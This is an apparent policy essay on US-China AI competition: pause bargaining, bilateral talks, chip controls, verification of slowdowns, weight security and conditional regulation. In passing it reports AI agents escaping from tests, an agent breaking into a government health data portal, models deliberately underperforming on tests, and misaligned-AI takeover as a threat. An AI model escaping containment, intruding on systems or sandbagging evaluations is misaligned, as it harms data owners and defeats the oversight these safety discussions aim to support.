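Gan's invented payoffs for two rival countries show how a country might weaken its bargaining position by committing to a pause whatever its rival does. If the United States offers to pause only together with China, China does better by agreeing, because a joint pause is worth 2.5 to it and a race is worth 1.0. If Congress has already ordered a pause regardless, China can get 3.2 by advancing alone, which is more than the 2.5 it would get by joining. This objection to an unconditional pause is weaker if Chinese leaders themselves fear losing control of AI, because advancing alone would then be worth less to them.

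Doing nothing at home also makes cooperation harder. On 24 September 2026, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Xi, standing next to him hours later, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. As long as neither government has binding national rules on loss of control, each can use the other's inaction as an excuse.

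Supporters of regulation also hope that American rules will strengthen Chinese officials who want caution. Outsiders can rarely see such effects, but disclosure may have had such an effect. American companies and METR published accounts of how AI agents had escaped from tests in the summer, and in September China's cybersecurity standards committee described very similar incidents in its framework. Nobody outside the committee knows how much those accounts influenced it.

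Rival states sometimes copy each other's laws. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 borrowed heavily from Europe's GDPR, though it left state agencies with wide powers over citizens' data. China might similarly copy a foreign rule on testing AI models for biological risks, which would reduce the risk of misuse even if China accepted no limit on government surveillance.

The most practical way a domestic law can help cooperation is by giving the government information to share. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but a government can only warn about incidents it has heard of. Under SB 53, developers report to California rather than the federal government, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. CCTV's *World Weekly* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, reported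 that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government institute's health data portal in June and that the company apologised publicly on 28 September. A warning that took three months would be useless in a fast-moving emergency. A federal law that made companies look for such incidents and report them quickly would make the channel with Beijing more useful, and would reduce the United States' lead very little.

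Some people in both countries see a role for California. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, California state senator Jerry McNerney said that Washington might move slowly but his state could go first, building trust and institutions that others could adopt later. California set a precedent in climate policy when it signed a memorandum with China's main planning agency in 2013. But a US state cannot conclude a treaty by itself, and the White House is trying to override the state laws that McNerney's idea depends on.

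### The July letter and Amodei's three steps

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request avoids much of the bargaining problem, because a country can help build such tools without first slowing down. The United States has since discussed testing and alerts with China, but Trump's wish to leave AI policy where it was is hard to reconcile with the letter's larger aim.

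Amodei's September essay set out three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

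In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-run *Global Times* interviewed three Chinese researchers who made similar criticisms. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

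Xiang identifies a real difficulty. From Beijing's point of view, the plan lets American companies agree among themselves while the United States restricts China's chips, and only then invites China to negotiate from a weaker position. Some Americans read it similarly. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". But China's commerce ministry has its own reasons to attack anyone who defends chip controls, and as Stan observes, it treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

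Beijing's reply was also less of a refusal than it sounded. The *Global Times* published it on 14 September, the same day the Chinese government released its framework on loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Less than two weeks later, China agreed to the dialogue and the alert channel. Chinese officials apparently object much more to an American plan for slowing China down than to discussing the risks.

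There has been progress on all three steps since then, most of all on the first. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Companies carried out a small part of the second step by signing the White House Accord. The third step has led to talks but no limits on development. In early December, Amodei doubted that even a temporary halt joined by other major countries could last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He preferred other ways to slow AI worldwide, including national regulations, chip export controls and limits on distillation. The export controls and distillation limits would mainly restrict China, so they are unlikely to change how Beijing sees the plan.

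### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI since 2023, with a long gap after the change of US president. The table lists the main results.

| Date | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco area | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Geneva | One meeting on risks and governance |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
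| May 2026 | China | Agreement in principle to new government talks |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | A dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI |

The September talks began alongside trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. During Xi's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to meet again in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV he understood that the incident channel was already operating.

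Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be valuable, because countries that test models differently may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But as late as 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 玉渊谭天 commentary listed other questions for the talks to settle, including what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a country must report one, and what happens if it doesn't.

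Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account mentions no specific military agreement. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

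Such an understanding could still prevent an accidental war. CNN reported in September that an American analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that the military was preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. But a human was already involved, and the military still nearly acted on the mistake. The understanding also doesn't affect how fast companies develop AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump was still rejecting global regulation on the day of the meeting.

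These talks made progress while the United States had no binding federal law on frontier AI, so a government evidently does not need one to start negotiating, though it may need one to carry out an agreement. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on compulsory tests, Washington could not currently make American companies comply, because its reviews are voluntary.

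### Do chip controls and talk of winning prevent agreement?

The first argument against export controls is that they damage trust. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology", and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Asked that day about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Chinese officials who suspect that safety talk is a cover for containment can cite all of this as evidence.

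Export controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify. Unlike China's own chips, Nvidia's pass through a supply chain that the United States and its allies can monitor, and a manufacturer could add location tags to them. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If that continues, American officials will know less about where China's computing power is.

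Talk of winning adds to the problem if Chinese leaders take it literally. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects a rival to gain permanent military superiority has reason to hide its best projects and distrust any pause that leaves the rival ahead.

Defenders of the controls can answer that pressure sometimes gets China to negotiate. In 2015 the Obama administration threatened sanctions over the hacking of American companies. Beijing sent a senior delegation to Washington, and within weeks Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a time, although the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Chip controls also give Washington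 something to offer in negotiations, because Beijing wants them loosened.

Events in 2026 give this view some support, since the talks continued despite new controls and insults. But everything the two countries have agreed so far requires little of either. China's willingness to set up an alert channel under pressure does not show that it would accept limits on its best developers under the same pressure. Security talks can also collapse over other disputes. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the current thaw.

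A control works as a bargaining tool only if the other side can get it relaxed or removed by changing its behaviour. Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Amodei wants the controls tightened whether or not China cooperates. Controls that stay in place whatever China does may be worth having for the time they gain, but they give Beijing no reason to agree to anything.

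### Which states cooperate?

The record on international AI agreements does not clearly show that countries that gain from strict American rules would be less willing to cooperate, although opponents of those rules often assume they would be.

| Agreement or vote | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration on frontier AI risks, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
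| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Most members endorsed |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI declaration in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | France, Germany and others endorsed |
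| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Against | For | Members for |

The European Union has been the most consistent supporter of international cooperation on AI, while American support has changed with the president. The Biden administration led the first UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI in March 2024, which China co-sponsored, and then supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI. Under Trump, the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

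China supports agreements at the UN, where it has many allies, more readily than those that Western governments write. It also builds its own institutions, such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation as a way for developing countries to share in AI, so we can infer little from a country's membership about whether it would accept limits on dangerous models.

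Signatures are weak evidence because most of these texts are not binding. The Council of Europe's treaty binds states that ratify it, but it exempts activities related to national security. Whether states have kept promises that required sacrifices is better evidence, and neither side's record is reassuring. The United States says China went back to commercial hacking after 2015. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese negotiators have reason to wonder whether an American promise would outlast the president who made it. A law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse than an executive order, which is another way regulation at home could help.

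The claim that cooperation would be easier if the United States led in AI than if China did is better supported when it rests on openness. A foreign government can learn a lot about American AI companies from journalists, lawsuits, whistleblowers and published reports. China's secrecy would make a Chinese lead harder to monitor, even if Beijing were as willing as Washington to sign an agreement.

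### When rivals matched restraint, and when they did not

The best-known warning about one-sided restraint concerns biological weapons. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited American work to defence, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. This helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing or possessing biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was only in 1992 that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military was responsible.

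Nixon's decision led to a treaty but did not restrain the Soviet Union. The treaty had no inspections, and Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. But the Soviet programme was already decades old in 1969, so American restraint did not create it. The United States gave up little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. An American AI developer that stopped while a secret Chinese project continued might lose much more.

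Nuclear testing has a more encouraging history. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 with a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared in advance. But on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections.

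Restraint sometimes went unanswered for years. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about 18 months. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests and ordered a permanent end to them after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. China carried out seven more tests before announcing its own moratorium in July 1996, and it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

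An important similarity to the present dispute is that the country that was behind kept testing until it had much of what it wanted. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and China carried out only 45 in total. Congress could safely wait because a few Chinese tests did not threaten the American nuclear deterrent. A similar delay could be dangerous in AI if the last few months of development were decisive. Nuclear tests were also much easier to monitor than AI development, since large explosions leave radioactive debris or shake the ground.

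### What checking a slowdown would involve

Inspectors of an AI slowdown would have to detect computing that looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Most proposals combine several methods:

1. Governments count advanced chips as factories make them and keep track of who owns them.
2. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres, using satellite pictures, electricity use and purchases of cooling equipment.
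3. Inspectors check what the chips in declared data centres are doing.
4. Evaluators and whistleblowers inside companies watch for research that machines cannot detect.

Larger training runs are harder to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip can carry out about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days. That much computing would take nearly 70 megawatts at the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. A cheat could spread the same run over a year and use about 8,000 chips and 17 megawatts, which would be much easier to disguise as an ordinary data centre. A run ten times as large would need ten times as many chips and ten times as much power over the same period.

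For declared data centres, Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights while developers keep records of how they trained it. Inspectors could then repeat small pieces of the training and see whether the results match. They would not need to repeat much. If a developer used a fraction *h* of its computing for forbidden work and inspectors checked *n* random pieces, the chance of catching it would be

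1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If forbidden work were hidden in 1 percent of the computing, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding some of it, assuming that the records are genuine and that inspectors can recognise such work. The checks would not detect a secret data centre.

A limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs, because much of the relevant research consists of small experiments and a new algorithm can fit on a memory stick. Evaluators who work inside a company are the most promising way to check, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. But Chinese officials have no particular reason to believe an American nonprofit's report about an American company, and Americans would be just as sceptical of a Beijing institute's report about DeepSeek. Each side might demand its own inspectors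 or neutral ones, and each would worry that the inspectors it let in were stealing secrets.

Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually combine these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Existing methods could probably support a limit on very large, declared training runs, with intelligence agencies looking for secret ones, but not yet a reliable ban on using AI to improve AI.

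Amodei's proposal to the UN Security Council allows for this. It starts with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and moves on to systems for checking that countries keep their promises. Nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons, so states would give up little by signing the first agreement, and their signatures would show little about whether they are willing to slow down.

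Governments could test the harder methods on their own companies before asking a rival to accept them. The United States began doing this in 2023, when an executive order from President Biden required companies to report the largest training runs and computing clusters to the government. Trump later revoked the order. SB 53 does not require developers to declare where their chips are or what each data centre is doing.

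## Can rules be designed so that they do not hand over the lead?

A safety law reduces a country's lead less if some of its duties also make that country's models harder to copy, if it covers foreign models too, or if its most burdensome parts apply only when the danger is high. People on both sides of the dispute have proposed such features. Each can fail, and some work only while the lead is long.

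### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. In the 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal an automated AI researcher, run it with less caution than its American developer, and reach superintelligence first. Strong security would help prevent such a theft and would also help contain dangerous models. Scott Alexander points out in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that securing a data centre against spies also stops a hostile AI from hacking its way out.

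A security rule can save more of the lead by preventing theft than it loses by delaying developers. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, with a 40 percent chance that theft will erase the lead. The expected lead is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 months. If a rule delays developers by a month but cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 7, or 6.3 months. With these invented numbers, the rule increases the expected lead as long as the delay is shorter than about 2.7 months.

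RAND, an American research institute, ranks the security of AI weights from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. The Institute for Progress says that AI companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing their weights. It wants government agencies to agree on guidelines for levels 4 and 5 and to build a prototype secure data centre. RAND estimates that a pilot would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale version up to $345 million, which is about three days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

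Delay may be the larger drawback. Anthropic postponed training its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage from Amodei's November essay in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A law that demanded level 5 immediately could stop all frontier training, because no company could comply.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, and rivals may also tamper with a model. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute accuses Chinese actors of hacking into training data and planting false information. Tight security can also keep out evaluators, so a security law should guarantee them access.

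### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips to reduce smuggling. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key inside it, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

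Alexander adds that governments could use the same technology to monitor a future international pause. The Institute for Progress thinks reliable checks would also let the United States export more chips to friendly countries. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the bill and two others that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

Location checks cannot detect who is using a chip. The White House has said that Moonshot used cloud services to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Those chips would have passed a location check. Officials also have to act on the results of the checks, and Alexander put the budget of the bureau that fights chip smuggling at only about $50 million a year.

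### Choosing which developers to cover

Size thresholds spare small companies the fixed costs of compliance. California combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, while Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. The Institute for Progress reports that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with 10^25 operations next year and 10^24 the year after. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more small developers. They could instead base the threshold on what a model can do, but somebody would have to test the model to know whether the law applied.

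Thresholds can also exempt the foreign rivals that worry opponents of regulation. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of Europe's compute threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models are probably larger, but distillation can keep a training run small, and a company that gives its models away may never earn the $500 million in revenue that triggers California's heaviest duties.

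If a law covers every model on the market, an American developer does not lose customers at home to a foreign one that skips the tests. Such a law is easier to enforce on the largest downloadable models than on small ones. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most businesses would rent those chips from a cloud company, which the law can regulate. But criminals can rent them abroad, and many developers also release smaller models that run on one computer.

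A market rule can backfire if it makes closed American models more expensive while Chinese open-weight models remain free, because some customers would then switch to models with weaker safeguards. The rule also would not affect a dangerous model that a Chinese company uses only in China.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner suggested that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of rapid self-improvement. Suppose that a country is 12 months ahead and about to take a dangerous step, such as letting a new model design its successor. It waits three months to test the model and repair its faults. Its rival keeps going at full speed, and the country is still nine months ahead when it takes the step. In general,

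remaining lead = *L* − *vw*,

where *L* is the lead at the start, *w* is the length of the wait, and *v* is the rival's speed during the wait as a share of its normal speed. Chinese developers still have several months' worth of American models to learn from, so *v* would probably stay close to 1 during a short wait.

How much of its advantage a leader loses by waiting depends on how fast AI is improving. The Institute for Progress says that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. At that rate, a 12-month lead makes the leader's models 2^(12/5), or 5.3, times as capable at hacking as the rival's. A three-month wait would cut the lead to nine months and the multiple to 3.5, reducing the advantage by about a third.

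The example works less well with the eight-month lead that the United States probably has. Two three-month waits would leave two months, which is too little for a third wait unless the lead recovers in between. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set research back by roughly two to six weeks per model. Over six generations of models, that adds up to three to eight months, and an eight-month delay would use up the whole lead.

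A country would also be unwise to use up its whole lead. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. The company would pause once its AI was capable enough to take over safety research, and would use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It would keep the rest so that the AI had time to build its successors safely. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the plan.

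Another danger is that the lead is shorter than officials think. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap since 2023 range from four to 14 months. If the true lead is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the risks of waiting are:

| Length of wait | Chance that the rival overtakes | Chance of having less than two months' lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 10% |
| 6 months | 20% | 40% |
| 9 months | 50% | 70% |

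On these assumptions, a three-month wait looks fairly safe, while a nine-month wait is about as likely to lose the lead as to keep it. The range is based only on models that outsiders can test, so a secret project or an undiscovered theft could make even the three-month wait dangerous.

Competition between American companies creates a different problem. Suppose one American company is 12 months ahead of China and two months ahead of a domestic rival. If the leader alone waits three months, the rival catches up after two and takes the dangerous step without any extra testing. The United States is then still ten months ahead of China, but the leader's wait has not made that step safer. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them can use much of the national lead by itself.

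A law that binds all of them solves this problem even if China does nothing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company acting alone would have two to nine months for safety work, compared with one to three years if the US government secured the time, and about ten years under strong international cooperation. The one-to-three-year estimate assumes a longer lead than the United States has now, so the government would have to extend the lead as well as regulate.

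### Rules that tighten when tests show danger

A law can leave developers mostly alone until tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The Institute for Progress builds its proposals for automated AI research around such triggers. By its criteria, a policy should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
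- be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse.

The institute makes 23 recommendations that it thinks meet these criteria.

| Area | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Laws on risk management, incident reports, whistleblowers and model behaviour |
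| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, and more intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines with danger thresholds and agreed responses |
| Verification | 6 | A public-private consortium, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics |
| Extending the lead | 7 | Tighter chip controls, protection of weights, less distillation, more electricity |
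| International cooperation | 2 | Shared guidelines with China and other countries |

Hardly any of this would slow a developer today. The only new legal duties that directly target how companies manage automated research are about transparency, and the CAISI guidelines would not be binding. The government would encourage companies to redirect people and compute only if automated research crossed a danger threshold. The institute hopes concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about how fast AI will improve itself reach a compromise.

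Agreeing on the measurement may be harder. The institute notes that Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no speed-up as of August 2026. A trigger might therefore have gone off under one set of results but not the other. Models can also deliberately do badly on tests, and a company that runs its own tests has a reason to prefer a reassuring result.

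The response is also vague. Crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of moving resources, so officials could consider it and do nothing. That flexibility protects companies from a false alarm, but it lets them lobby against acting on a real one. Anthropic's present delay has a similar weakness. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei says he could extend the delay if he is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". But the company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

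Triggers tend to take effect late, when each month of delay loses the most ground. The institute concedes that enforcing limits only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage, which is one reason it wants to extend the lead first. It thinks tighter chip controls could add several months to the current eight-month lead, and it cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more. It says the lead might exceed two years in the best case. That seems optimistic, because the current lead and the gain from stopping distillation add up to about 15 months, so chip controls would have to add at least nine.

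Better verification would let the government enforce a trigger on foreign developers too, if their governments agreed. The institute proposes a contest in which teams run small AI clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others. But it estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and verification might not be ready by then.

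### Rules that depend on what rivals do

A conditional law could take effect only when rivals accept equivalent limits. Alternatively, it could start immediately and relax if they have not matched it by a deadline. In June 2026 Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down. His doubt reflects a weakness of such offers, which require no sacrifice if nobody expects rivals to meet the condition.

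According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would have the United States regulate first and then invite China to match its rules, partly because he expects slowing the United States to slow China too. His group's preferred plan still relies on China's agreement, and *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin".

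The main objection to conditional rules is that they let the least careful rival set everyone's standard. If an American testing law lapsed whenever China lacked an equivalent, Beijing could in effect repeal it by not passing one. Companies have already written such conditions for themselves. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

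Unconditional rules have the opposite weakness, since a rival can use the pause to catch up without offering anything in return.

Which problem is worse depends on how much of the lead a rule gives up. In the earlier pair of illustrative examples, a one-sided law cut total risk by 2.9 percentage points when conditions were favourable and raised it by 1.15 points when they were not. A clause that cancelled the law if rivals refused to match it would prevent the added risk in the unfavourable case but lose the larger safety gain in the favourable one. Such conditions therefore make most sense for long waits and limits on compute, and little sense for incident reports, containment standards or protection of weights, which give up little of the lead or help preserve it.

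Legislators could also limit how far a rule relaxes. A 90-day wait might fall to 14 days if China refused to slow down, while the duty to test and contain models stayed in force. China would still gain something by cooperating, because it would face a slower American competitor, but its refusal would not remove the basic safeguards.

The ai2040 roadmap includes a more flexible version called "China match", in which American companies go only as fast as China would go by default. The roadmap recommends this when American companies can coordinate but cannot keep their secrets, and China advances mainly through leaks. According to the roadmap, slowing down early would then give up almost none of the lead, because a faster American company would mostly be speeding up its rival. If China's own research matters more than leaks, as it seems to, slowing down would give up more of the lead.

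Matching also requires someone to estimate China's speed, and American companies would benefit if the estimate were too high. If China adopted the same policy and both sides overestimated each other, each would speed up in response to the other. An agency such as CAISI could publish the estimate and its methods, so that a company could not get its rules relaxed just by announcing that China was about to overtake it.

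### Joint rules among democracies

Amodei's plan for common standards among democratic countries would stop developers from escaping an American law by moving to a country such as Britain, and would give them the same requirements across one large market. Few frontier developers are based outside the United States and China, so allied laws would bind few additional companies. Allies matter more for the supply chain. The MATCH Act, which Amodei and the Institute for Progress support, would have the US government negotiate with allied governments to keep an important class of chip-making machines out of China, or impose controls alone if they refused.

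Government involvement could also solve a legal problem for the companies. Competitors that agree among themselves to develop products more slowly risk breaking antitrust law. The Institute for Progress wants an antitrust exemption for a narrower purpose, which is to let companies share information about distillation and similar threats. It supports a bill on the subject but warns that, under the current wording, companies might have to go through most of a lawsuit before the exemption protected them.

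A club of democracies leaves out China and the Gulf states. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, criticises an essay Amodei published in June for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance that excludes autocracies. The Institute for Progress would include China in technical work on guidelines and verification. That seems more likely to produce rules that bind both sides.

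Joint rules can also end up only as strict as the least willing government will accept. A standard acceptable to the current American administration would probably require less of developers than the EU's AI Act already does.
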